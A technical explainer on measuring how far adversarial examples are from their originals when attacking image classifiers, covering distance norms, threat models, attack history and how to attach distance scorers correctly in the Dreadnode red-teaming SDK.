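# Measuring how far an adversarial example is from its original in automated attacks

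## Adversarial examples and what the attacker is allowed to change

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, while the right answer stays the same. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture's brightness values and return one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs that AlexNet, a neural network for image classification, had labelled correctly. The changes were so small that they magnified them tenfold to show them in print. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their figure as an ostrich.

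The *original*, written $x$, is the unaltered picture. An attack program makes altered copies of it and tries them on the classifier. Each copy is a *candidate*, $x'$, and its value-by-value difference from the original is the *perturbation*, $\delta = x' - x$. A candidate is an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it although it should still carry the original's label. The classifier must label the original correctly, or there is nothing to attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who accepts any wrong label needs no change for the other 20% of pictures.

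A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, with one per pixel in a grey-scale image and three per pixel in a colour image, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Inception v3, the largest network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. An attacker who controls the image can change any of them.

### Why there has to be a limit

If the attacker may change all of these numbers by any amount, they can replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of an apple. The classifier then correctly outputs "apple", but a test program that only compares the output with the old label, "cat", counts this as a successful attack.

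Let $f$ be the classifier's answer and $c$ the true label. Attack programs usually count a success when $f(x') \neq c(x)$, meaning that the answer for the candidate $x'$ differs from the true label of the *original* $x$. A real error requires $f(x') \neq c(x')$. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, observes that the evaluations in this literature assume $c(x) = c(x')$. The apple violates that assumption, and the classifier's output cannot show this. *SoK* gives a second purpose for the limit, which is to avoid raising suspicion.

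Researchers require a candidate adversarial example to stay close to the original, and they use closeness as a proxy for whether the true label is unchanged and whether anyone would notice the change. Without this requirement, the search is trivial. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) points out that an adversarial example always exists, though the perturbation need not be small.

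### Four ways to measure a perturbation

An automated attack needs a numerical measure of how close a candidate is to the original, and nearly all work in this field uses one or more of four distances. For example, if the original is a picture of four grey pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) and the candidate has the values (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7), the perturbation is (0, 0.1, 0, −0.2).

| Distance | In words | Formula | In the example |
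|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many values differ | $\#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}$ | 2 |
| L1 | The sum of the differences, ignoring sign | $\sum_i \lvert \delta_i \rvert$ | 0.3 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of squared differences | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | about 0.22 |
| L-infinity | The largest single difference | $\max_i \lvert \delta_i \rvert$ | 0.2 |

L1 and L2 are cases of one general formula, the $p$-norm, with $p = 1$ and $p = 2$:

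$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \delta_i \rvert^p \right)^{1/p}$$

As $p$ grows, the largest difference dominates the sum and the result approaches L-infinity. By convention L0 uses the same notation, but it counts the entries that differ.

The changes an attacker can make depend on which distance is limited. A limit on L-infinity lets the attacker change every pixel, but none of them by much. A limit on L0 lets them change only a few pixels, but by any amount, even from black to white. A limit on L1 restricts the total amount of change, however the attacker spreads it. L2 also takes the whole change into account, but it squares each difference, so one large difference counts for more than many small ones with the same sum.

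The L0 distance between two colour images depends on whether pixels or colour values are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, but in an earlier attack they compare with, each colour value counts separately. Changing all three values of one pixel therefore adds 1 to the distance by their method and 3 by the earlier one.

The same change can have very different distances under the four measures. Shifting every pixel of a 28 × 28 grey-scale image by 0.25 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.25, an L2 distance of 7, an L1 distance of 196 and an L0 distance of 784. A reported distance of 0.25 therefore means very little unless the measure is named.

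### The threat model

How much change to permit depends on who the attacker is assumed to be and what they want. Security researchers set this out in a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current reference for the terms. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Attacks that use adversarial examples are classed as *evasion attacks*. The attacker targets a trained model in use and aims for an integrity violation, meaning that the model produces outputs that suit the attacker instead of its owner. This requires control over the model's inputs, while other kinds of attack involve control over the training data or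 the model's parameters.

The attacker's goal has a large effect on distance. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, as Szegedy and colleagues did with the ostrich. In an *untargeted* attack, any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner ran targeted attacks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and compared the easiest wrong digit, a random one and the hardest one for each image. Using the same classifier and one of their best-performing attack set-ups throughout, they found a mean L2 distance of 1.94 for the easiest digit, 3.47 for the random one and 6.03 for the hardest.

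**Knowledge.** An attacker with *white-box* access knows the whole model and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error would respond to a small change in each input value. With *black-box* access, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks into *score-based* ones, where the attacker sees the model's confidence values, and *decision-based* ones, where the attacker sees only the final label. Suya and colleagues add a middle case, in which the service returns confidences for only the few most likely labels. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model and might, for instance, know its architecture but not its parameters. The level of access doesn't affect the measurement of distance, because the attacker always has both the original and the candidate to compare.

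**Permitted change.** This part specifies a distance measure and a *budget*, the largest distance the attacker may reach, usually written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). It must also keep candidates valid. A pixel cannot be darker than black, so image attacks keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Other kinds of data have stricter rules.

The settings of an attack program often follow this scheme closely. In SecML, a Python library for attacks on machine-learning models, a tester enters a target label (or leaves it empty for an untargeted attack), chooses L1 or L2, and sets a maximum distance and lower and upper bounds for the values. The documentation is inconsistent about the default distance type and maximum. The function signature has L1 with a maximum of 0, while the description below it has L2 with a maximum of 1, so it is safer to set both by hand.

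### Smallest perturbation or fixed budget

With the threat model settled, researchers pose the attacker's problem in one of two standard forms. In the *smallest-perturbation* form, the attacker insists on the error and makes the distance as short as possible. For a targeted attack with target label $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

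In the *fixed-budget* form, the attacker accepts any distance up to $\varepsilon$ and makes the model as wrong as possible within it. Here $L$ is the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label:

$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\, c(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

A smallest-perturbation test gives a distance for each original, while a fixed-budget test records whether the attack succeeded on each original, which gives a success rate at $\varepsilon$. In theory, either set of results determines the other. If the nearest adversarial example to an image is at distance 1.6, a perfect attack succeeds with a budget of 2 and fails with a budget of 1. Real searches are imperfect, so the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest one, and a failed search does not prove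 that there is no adversarial example within the budget.

### Where the limits came from, 2013 to 2017

Both forms go back to 2013. What follows is history, and later attacks have overtaken most of these methods, but the conventions have stuck.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the smallest-perturbation problem with L2. The exact problem was too hard to solve, so they minimised a weighted sum of distance and loss and searched for the weight that gave the closest misclassified image. Their published distortions are root-mean-square values per pixel, not plain L2. For one small network on MNIST, the average was 0.058, which corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6 (0.058 times 28, the square root of 784 pixels). Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial perturbations, caused no errors on the same network, which shows that the direction of a change matters as well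 as its size.

In the same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently used the fixed-budget form in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, the date of the online copy). They argued against stopping at the nearest error, because a defender can defeat an input that has only just crossed the classifier's decision boundary by shifting the threshold a little. A sensible attacker therefore uses the whole budget to produce a confident error. The distance was meant to reflect the effort or cost of manipulating the input, and had little to do with whether a person could see the change. In their main experiment, on malicious PDF files, the distance was the number of keywords the attacker added to a file, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier.

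Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved to L-infinity and gave it a rationale. Digital images commonly store 8 bits per value, which throws away any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. If no value moves by more than the storage format can record, a classifier has no good reason to change its answer. Yet such changes can add up. In a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the attacker can shift each of the $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction its weight favours. The sum then moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, while the L-infinity distance stays at $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are. For the 268,203 inputs of Inception v3 and an $\varepsilon$ of 1/255, that would come to about 1,050 times the average weight. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow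 and colleagues argued that they are linear enough, and proposed an attack that takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, c(x))\right)$$

Carlini and Wagner again searched for the smallest perturbation, with separate attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimised a weighted sum, $\lVert \delta \rVert_p + k \cdot g(x+\delta)$, where $g$ is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the target label. They found that the smallest weight $k$ that still produced an error usually worked best, since a large weight made the search favour causing the error over keeping the distance small. Their attacks succeeded on every image against a defence that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5%.

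Finally, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the budget part of a promise about the model. They first define a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, then train the model to keep its loss low on the worst member of the set:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack. If the loss is small for every perturbation in $S$, no permitted attack can fool the model. This is a much stronger claim than saying that several attacks failed, but it covers only the perturbations in $S$. Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity limit, wanted $S$ to capture which images look alike to people, and left better notions of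 similarity to future research.

### "Label unchanged" and "change unnoticed"

Over these four years the distance limit served several purposes. Biggio and colleagues used it to represent the attacker's effort, Goodfellow and colleagues tied it to the precision of the data, and Mądry and colleagues meant it to capture visual similarity. In image work today it mostly supports the two claims from the cat and the apple, that the label is unchanged and that the change goes unnoticed. People tend to treat these as one claim, but one would check the label by showing somebody the candidate and asking what it is, and check whether the change goes unnoticed by asking if they can see a difference from the original.

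Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation too small to see does not normally change what a picture shows. That is reasonable, since people who cannot tell the altered image from the original will hardly give it a different name. But a perturbation can also be visible and leave the label unchanged. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, which is a quarter of the way from black to white at every pixel. They defended this visible change on the ground that the digits are essentially ink or no ink, and that people read the altered images without difficulty. The attack still worked, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong.

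Keeping a change within budget also doesn't guarantee that the original label is still correct. Biggio and colleagues pushed a handwritten "3" towards "7" under an L1 limit equal to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. In one version of the attack, which favoured images resembling real sevens, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits, and it is hard to say what its correct label would be.

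"Unnoticed" is also ambiguous, because it depends on whether the viewer can see the original. If an attack replaces a photograph of a cat with an ordinary photograph of an apple, a viewer who has the original will notice the change, but one who sees only the apple has no reason to be suspicious. A candidate can therefore look genuine even though its true label has changed, so its label must be checked even if it would not raise suspicion.

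NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. In the same NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues describe image attacks with changes that a human may be unable to observe and images that humans still assign to the original class, but the glossary definition requires neither. Experiments are needed to determine whether people overlook a change of a given size, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. Some attackers do not need to hide their changes. The claim that the original label still applies is harder to give up, because evaluators cannot tell an error from a correct reply without knowing the right answer.

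## Attaching the distance scorer to the candidate input

The classifier's reply shows whether an attack succeeded, but not how much the attacker changed the image. To measure the change, the test program has to compare the candidate image with the original. If the framework passes the reply to every scoring function by default, the tester has to configure the distance function to receive the candidate image instead.

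The running example is the Python software development kit (SDK) from Dreadnode, a company that makes tools for AI red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. In the SDK's image tutorial, the tester tries to make a classifier label a photograph of a cat as "Granny Smith", a variety of apple. The tester writes a function, `classify_image`, that takes one argument, `image`. It passes the picture to the classifier and returns the reply, which is JSON text containing a label and a confidence value, such as "Cat" and 0.98. In the SDK, this function is called a *task*.

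### One trial from start to finish

A *trial* covers everything that happens to one candidate:

1. The search proposes a candidate. The tutorial uses SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), which adds a little random noise to one pixel or region of the current image.
2. The SDK applies any *transforms* the tester has added, in the order listed. A transform is an operation on the input, such as blurring it or changing its contrast.
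3. The target receives the result as the argument `image` and returns an output.
4. The scorers run, and each turns part of the trial into a number.
5. The search uses the scores to choose the next candidate. SimBA keeps its latest change if the classifier's confidence in the wrong label went up, and otherwise drops it.

The tester may also set constraints, and Dreadnode discards trials that fail them. After the run, the results object holds each trial's candidate, output and score.

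### What an unbound scorer compares

According to Dreadnode's *Scorers* guide, a scorer turns an output into a metric. Scoring the output is the default, and it suits most scorers. The tutorial's success scorer, for instance, needs only the JSON reply, where it looks up the confidence for "Granny Smith".

An image distance scorer compares two images, but unless the tester specifies otherwise, the SDK gives it the original image and the JSON reply. The scorer can't subtract a label from pixel values, so it will probably raise an error on the first trial. That is the best outcome, because the tester notices at once. If the scorer's `catch` setting is on (it is off by default), Dreadnode logs such errors as warnings, and the attack continues without a usable distance.

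The mistake is much harder to spot when the target returns an image. If the target model removes noise from photographs, for example, an unbound distance scorer compares the original with the cleaned-up photograph and returns a plausible number that measures the model's behaviour rather than the attacker's changes. The tester can expose the mistake by submitting the original itself. A correctly attached scorer then returns zero, while an unbound one returns the distance between the original and its cleaned-up version.

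### The binding, piece by piece

The fix takes one line, in which `dn` is the usual short name for the Dreadnode package:

```python
distance = dn.scorers.image_distance(cat_photo).bind(dn.TaskInput("image"))
```

`image_distance(cat_photo)` creates a scorer and stores the original in it as the reference, but doesn't compare any images yet. The reference should stay the same for the whole run, while the candidate image changes with every trial.

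**`.bind(...)`** returns a new scorer. Dreadnode specifies that this scorer receives the bound object instead of whatever the caller passes in, so the classifier's reply no longer reaches it. A tester who calls `distance.bind(...)` without saving the result and then gives `distance` to the attack has probably attached the unbound version.

`TaskInput("image")` is a placeholder that the SDK replaces on each trial with the current task's input of that name. The name "image" has to match the argument name in the tester's function and does not specify the data type. For a function defined as `classify(photo)`, the placeholder would be `TaskInput("photo")`.

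If the tester leaves the name out, the SDK uses the first input it has logged. That works for a function with one argument, but if a function takes a customer number and then a picture, the scorer would probably receive the customer number. For functions with several arguments, Dreadnode also has a setting, `input_param_name`, that selects which argument receives the candidate. The name in the binding should match this setting.

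The tester then lists the scorer among the attack's objectives and gives each objective a direction:

```python
objectives={"apple_confidence": apple_score, "l2_distance": distance},
directions=["maximize", "minimize"],
```

The attack sets the direction, minimize or maximize, and the scorer returns the same distance either way. The directions are a plain list, so they have to be in the same order as the objectives. If the two directions were swapped, the search would look for candidates that are far from the original and still classified correctly.

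In another example, Dreadnode names the distance objective "imperceptibility" and sets its direction to "minimize". Read literally, minimizing imperceptibility means making the change as noticeable as possible. The code is correct because the number is a distance, but anyone who later reads "imperceptibility: 0.22" in a log could easily assume that a higher value means a better-hidden change. The tutorial's name for the objective, "l2_distance", avoids this problem as long as the scorer computes L2.

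### `.bind` changes the source, `.adapt` changes the format

The SDK also has an `.adapt` method, which looks similar but instead applies a given function to the output before scoring. In an example from Dreadnode, the classifier returns a label and a confidence, but the scorer `contains("cat")` needs text. Adding `.adapt(lambda out: out["label"])` extracts the label so the scorer can search it for "cat".

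`.adapt` cannot replace `.bind` in a distance scorer because reshaping a reply cannot produce a candidate that the reply does not contain. An attack often needs both. For example, when a service returns only a label, Dreadnode uses `.adapt` in the scorer that checks whether the label has changed and `.bind` in the scorer that measures distance.

A distance scorer may need both methods if the picture is inside a larger structure. If the task's argument is a dictionary named `payload` with the picture under "photo", the tester can adapt the scorer to extract the picture, then bind the adapted scorer to `TaskInput("payload")`. Dreadnode's API reference for the SDK doesn't list `.adapt`, but it does list `as_scorer`, which does much the same conversion. If one of the two names raises an error, the other is worth trying.

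### The search's candidate and the image the target received

Transforms add a second altered image to each trial. Dreadnode explains that the search works with untransformed candidates while the target receives the transformed versions, so "the distance from the original" can refer to either image.

In the four-pixel picture from the previous section, the original is (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) and the candidate is (0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7). Suppose the tester adds a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours. The target then receives approximately (0.40, 0.43, 0.60, 0.60). The same blur would turn the original into (0.35, 0.40, 0.63, 0.70).

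| Images compared | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Candidate and original | 0.22 |
| Blurred candidate and original | 0.38 |
| Blurred original and original | 0.30 |
| Blurred candidate and blurred original | 0.12 |

The candidate is within the budget of 0.25, but the image the target received is over it at 0.38. Much of that distance comes from the blur, since blurring the original image without any changes from the search gives a score of 0.30. The blur also smooths out part of the search's own change, reducing it from 0.22 to 0.12.

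The right distance to use depends on who blurs the picture. If the attacker blurs it before sending it, the blurred picture is the one people might see, and its distance from the original is 0.38. If the blur stands for something that happens after the attacker sends the picture, such as a website compressing its uploads, the attacker has changed the picture by only 0.22.

In the website case, the tester should also check that the classifier labels the blurred original correctly. If it doesn't, the blur alone causes the error, and the tester should not count it as a success for the search. If the attacker does the blurring, the same error counts as a success at a distance of 0.30.

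`TaskInput("image")` should give the blurred image, because Dreadnode describes it as the image that goes into the `classify_image` task, and the transforms run before that point. For the image before the blur, the SDK has the placeholder `TrialCandidate`, which Dreadnode defines as the candidate of the current trial. There is no published example of a distance scorer bound to `TrialCandidate`, so this use needs a test. The tester can bind one scorer to each placeholder, switch on the blur and submit the unaltered original. The `TrialCandidate` scorer should return zero, and the `TaskInput` scorer should return the distance that the blur adds. In a run without transforms, the two should agree.

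Keeping both scorers for the whole run requires no extra queries and can reveal a transform that fails part of the time. When a transform's own `catch` setting is on, the transform tries to return its input unchanged if it hits an error. A blur that fails on some trials would then send the target unblurred images, and the two distances would be equal on those trials.

The candidate can also be a set of values instead of an image. For example, `optuna_search`, one of the SDK's search methods, proposes values for settings the tester chooses. A tester could use it to look for the brightness and rotation that fool a classifier, and the task itself would produce the altered picture. Neither placeholder would then hold a picture. The task can use the SDK's `log_input` function to log the finished picture as an input under a separate name, and the tester should then be able to bind `TaskInput` to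 that name. The same approach could capture the picture after the target's preprocessing, if the tester has access to that code.

### Faults and how they show

Most mistakes in attaching the scorer leave a recognisable pattern in the distances.

| Fault | What the scorer compares | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| No binding | The original and the classifier's output | An error, repeated warnings, or a plausible wrong number if the target returns images |
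| Wrong argument name | The original and a missing input | An error, or a constant distance if the placeholder has a default value |
| `.bind(cat_photo)` with no placeholder | The original and itself | Zero on every trial |
| Reference from another picture | The candidate and an unrelated picture | A large distance from the first trial, which barely moves |
| Reference updated during the run | The candidate and a recent candidate | A small distance that does not grow |
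| Original edited in place | The candidate and itself | Zero, although the picture has visibly changed |
| Directions in the wrong order | The right two images | A distance that the search drives upwards |

A wrong argument name normally causes an error, because `TaskInput` treats the input as required. But Dreadnode lets the tester supply a default for when the SDK can't find the named input. If that default is the original, misspelling the name produces a distance of zero on every trial, which makes the attack look extremely successful. Turning off logging of the task's inputs may have the same effect, since `TaskInput` appears to depend on it.

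Wrong references often come from looping over many pictures with a scorer created for the first one. The distances are then correct for the first picture, but for the rest they start high and stay high. Moving a candidate by an L2 distance of 1 changes its distance to any fixed image by at most 1, so if the reference is an unrelated picture at distance 100, the reported distance after a change of size 1 will be between 99 and 101.

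An updated reference is more dangerous because the error makes the attack look better. It can happen when the tester's code overwrites the current image variable after each accepted change and creates the scorer from that variable. Suppose SimBA changes one pixel value by 0.05 at a time and has made 400 accepted changes, each to a different value. The true L2 distance is 0.05 × √400 = 1.0. Measured from the previous image, it is 0.05, which is twenty times too small. The L-infinity distance would not reveal the fault here, because the largest single difference is 0.05 either way.

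In the tutorial, the search and the distance scorer receive the same image object. If a tester swaps in their own search and it edits that object in place, a common accident with Python arrays, the reference changes along with the candidate and the distance stays at zero. Giving the scorer its own copy of the original prevents this.

A few checks before the attack starts will catch most of these faults. The scorer must return zero when it compares the original with itself. It should also return the correct distance for a pair of images whose distance is already known. For example, the 28 × 28 picture from the previous section and a copy with every pixel raised by 0.25 should give an L2 distance of 7, provided the picture is dark enough that no value passes 1. Finally, the tester can run two complete trials, one with the unaltered original and one with a known change, to confirm that the scorer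 also receives the right image inside the framework.

Scoring the known pair also resolves a contradiction in the documentation about how to select L2. Dreadnode passes `method="l2"` to `image_distance` in its guide to custom scoring but `norm="l2"` in its overview of the SDK's components. The image tutorial passes neither and labels the result "l2_distance", which suggests that L2 is the default. Python usually rejects an argument name it doesn't recognise, so a wrong guess should fail before the attack sends any queries. Python's `help` function shows which name the installed version accepts.

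### Toolkits that need no binding

The Dreadnode SDK requires binding because it is a general framework, and the same scorers and searches also have to work for chatbots, where nearly everything of interest is in the output. Toolkits made only for adversarial examples can instead build the comparison into the attack.

Foolbox, a Python library of such attacks, did so in version 2. In Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, every attack takes a `criterion` and a `distance` as separate settings. The criterion defines success, which by default is any wrong label. The default distance is the mean squared error, which is related to L2 but on a different scale. The tester passes in the original with its correct label, and the attack creates the candidates itself. The attack therefore has both images, so the tester never has to specify which part of a trial the distance should use.

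The distance objects in Foolbox take a `reference` image, the `other` image and the bounds of the pixel values. The library offers mean squared error, mean absolute error, L-infinity and L0. The distance objects in the source code of Perceptron, a toolkit for robustness benchmarks, take the same inputs and compute the difference as `other` minus `reference`, scaled by the pixel range.

One Foolbox attack blurs the picture step by step until the classifier misclassifies it. Another searches through small rotations and shifts, by default up to 5 degrees and 5 pixels. The blur, rotation or shift is the attack itself, so the distance must be measured from the original to the altered picture, as with other transforms that the attacker applies.

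Building the comparison into the attack removes nearly all the faults in the table, but it gives the tester less freedom. A general framework lets the tester measure two versions of the image in one run, or measure a property of the input that the toolkit's makers did not anticipate.

### Distance as a built-in result

Dreadnode has since moved in the same direction. Some of its older ready-made image attacks already had a `norm` setting. In July 2026 it announced a larger set of attacks on conventional classifiers in *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026). The functions in that set that search for adversarial examples don't need a distance scorer.

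Dreadnode's *Evasion*, the guide to these functions, shows a call to `boundary_evasion`, which needs only the classifier's final label. The tester supplies the original as `original=` and chooses `norm="l2"` or `norm="linf"`. The result keeps the verdict separate from the measurements. `success` records whether the label changed, `distance_value` records how far the input moved, and `l0_changed` counts how many of its values differ. The platform's findings table labels the distance less clearly, under the heading "Score". A lower number there means the attacker needed a smaller change, which is worse for the model's owner.

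The tester still has to supply the right original, and these functions take it as a flat list of numbers, not an image file. Dreadnode's *Traditional ML Red Teaming* represents a handwritten digit as 64 values for an 8 × 8 picture or 784 for a 28 × 28 one, in the format the classifier's endpoint accepts. The company's own image example supplied the original incorrectly until the July release, which corrected it to fetch a real sample and pass that in.

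The functions also record the altered input, the classifier's answer and the running distance for the first 20 steps and every tenth step after that. Testers can check a reported distance by recomputing it from these records.

Dreadnode wrote these attacks itself rather than taking them from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used open-source library. Dreadnode uses ART only as an optional engine for *model extraction*, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on the model's answers, so choosing ART does not affect how the SDK measures a perturbation.

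The documentation is inconsistent about whether the SDK includes `image_distance`. The API reference uses it as the example for `.bind`, but Dreadnode's *Scorers Reference* doesn't list it among its more than 130 scorers, and the similarity section there covers only text. The pages also differ on how attacks are built. The tutorial builds an `Attack` from a search strategy, whereas Dreadnode's reference for its red-teaming module describes the ready-made attacks as combinations of "samplers" and a "study". A tester who starts from the tutorial should first check that the installed version has `image_distance`.

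If it doesn't, a replacement takes only a few lines, because the SDK lets testers turn their own functions into scorers:

```python
@dn.scorer(name="l2_distance")
def l2_distance(candidate: dn.Image) -> float:
    delta = candidate.to_numpy() - cat_photo.to_numpy()
    return float((delta ** 2).sum() ** 0.5)

distance = l2_distance.bind(dn.TaskInput("image"))
```

This scorer needs the binding for the same reason as `image_distance`. It also makes the choice of measure and the reference visible in the tester's own code.

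## Computing the distance and reading the number

Given the right two images, the scorer returns one distance per trial. The meaning of that number depends on the formula, how many values the image has, and the scale of those values. A log entry such as "distance: 3.18" includes none of these.

### A four-pixel image by hand

This example uses four grey pixels, stored in an image file as whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). One step on this scale is a *level*. The original is (50, 120, 120, 230) and the candidate is (50, 150, 120, 190), so the perturbation is (0, 30, 0, −40).

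- L0 is 2, because two of the four differences are not zero.
- L-infinity is 40, the largest difference when the sign is ignored.
- For L2, the squared differences are 0, 900, 0 and 1,600. They add up to 2,500, and the square root is 50.

On a scale from 0 to 1, every difference is 255 times smaller. L2 becomes 50/255, or about 0.196, and L-infinity becomes 0.157. L0 is still 2.

In Python, subtracting one image from the other can give wrong values because image libraries often return 8-bit integers that cannot hold negative numbers. 190 − 230 then gives 216 instead of −40, which makes L2 218 instead of 50. Converting both images to floating-point numbers before subtracting prevents this. The replacement scorer at the end of the previous section also needs this conversion if `to_numpy()` returns 8-bit integers.

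### How L2 grows with the image

If each of $n$ values changes by the same amount $a$, the L2 distance is $a\sqrt{n}$. A larger image therefore has a larger L2 distance for the same change per value. The table shows this when every value shifts by 8 levels, or 8/255 on the 0–1 scale.

| Image | Values | L2, scale 0–1 | L2, scale 0–255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 0.88 | 224 |
| 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 1.74 | 443 |
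| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 12.17 | 3,104 |
| 299 × 299 colour | 268,203 | 16.25 | 4,143 |

L-infinity is 8/255 in every row. Dividing each L2 distance by $\sqrt{n}$ makes it comparable across images of different sizes. The result is the *root-mean-square* (RMS) change, a kind of average change per value.

Neither L2 nor RMS shows how the change is spread. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives an L2 distance of √3, or 1.73. Shifting every value of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives almost the same distance. Reporting L-infinity as well distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 in the first and 0.03 in the second.

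One demonstration of the open-source library ART uses the HopSkipJump attack to try to make ResNet-50, an image classifier, mislabel a photograph of a koala. HopSkipJump needs only the classifier's final label. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original. The L2 distance between the two images fell from 15,147 at the start to 1,000.07 after 130 steps and 637 after 190.

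A distance of 1,000.07 on the 0–255 pixel scale is a small change per value, because a 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. Dividing the distance by √150,528, which is about 388, gives an RMS change of 2.6 levels per value, or 1% of the range. Dividing it by 255 instead converts it to 3.92 on the 0–1 scale.

### Two figures from Dreadnode's documentation

Dreadnode gives "L2 3.18" as an example of a HopSkipJump attack that fooled a model cheaply. It doesn't give the size or scale of the input, and the findings table it comes from covers a fraud model as well as a digit classifier. If the input is an image, 3.18 could mean any of the following:

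| Image | Scale | RMS change, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 64 values (8 × 8 digit) | 0–1 | 40% |
| 64 values (8 × 8 digit) | 0–16 | 2.5% |
| 784 values (28 × 28 digit) | 0–1 | 11% |
| 784 values (28 × 28 digit) | 0–255 | 0.04% |

The pixel values may run from 0 to 16, as they do in the 8 × 8 digits supplied with scikit-learn, a popular Python library. On that scale, "cheaply" is a fair description. If the same digit is on a 0–1 scale, the attacker has changed it by 40% of the range, and the image should be checked before using that word.

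The second figure is a setting. In its ready-made HopSkipJump attack, Dreadnode sets `norm="l2"` and `early_stopping_distance=0.05`, with the comment that the attack stops when the distance is small enough. The documentation doesn't specify whether the software divides the distance by anything. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the possible readings are far apart:

| If the distance is | A distance of 0.05 allows |
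|---|---|
| L2 on the 0–1 scale | 162 of the 150,528 values to move by one level each |
| L2 on the 0–255 scale | No change in a saved file, since moving one value by one level already gives 1 |
| RMS on the 0–1 scale | Every value to move by 12 levels |
| Mean squared error on the 0–1 scale | Every value to move by 57 levels |

The first row follows from dividing 0.05 by 1/255, which gives 12.75 levels, and squaring the result, which gives 162.6.

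Dreadnode's example for SimBA, which changes one pixel or region at a time, uses a stopping distance of 0.03 and a step size of 0.05 per pixel. Suppose each step changes one value by 0.05 on the 0–1 scale. If the distance is plain L2, the first change SimBA keeps takes the candidate past 0.03. If the distance is RMS, 1,000 kept changes to different values produce a distance of only 0.004 on a 224 × 224 colour image. A tester should find out which distance is used before copying the 0.03 threshold, because it is too strict to be met under L2 and too loose to matter under RMS.

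The stand-in classifier in Dreadnode's image tutorial returns "Granny Smith" when the average of `image.to_numpy()` is above 0.5, and "Cat" otherwise. On a 0–255 scale, it would label nearly every photograph "Granny Smith", including the unaltered cat, so `to_numpy()` probably returns values from 0 to 1. This doesn't establish which formula `image_distance` uses.

A logged distance may also have been transformed after it was measured. Dreadnode lists the operators `normalize`, `scale`, `remap_range` and `invert`, which change a scorer's result. `invert` replaces a score $x$ with $1 - x$, so a distance of 3.18 would appear as −2.18.

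### Formulas that people confuse with L2

Four formulas start from the same squared differences. For the four-pixel image above, they give these results:

| Name | Formula | Scale 0–255 | Scale 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | $\sqrt{\sum \delta_i^2}$ | 50 | 0.196 |
| Squared L2 | $\sum \delta_i^2$ | 2,500 | 0.038 |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \delta_i^2$ | 625 | 0.0096 |
| RMS | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum \delta_i^2}$ | 25 | 0.098 |

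A library listed by Julia Packages has a separate function for each of these, which makes them hard to mix up. Elsewhere, the labels are less reliable. ESA OpenSR's *Distance metrics*, a guide to comparing sharpened satellite images, defines L2 in words as the square root of the summed squares, but its formula is the mean squared error. For the four pixels, the written definition gives 50 and the formula gives 625. The Python library edflow describes its `l2_metric` function as "Pixelwise l2 distance mean", but the code returns plain L2 for each image without averaging.

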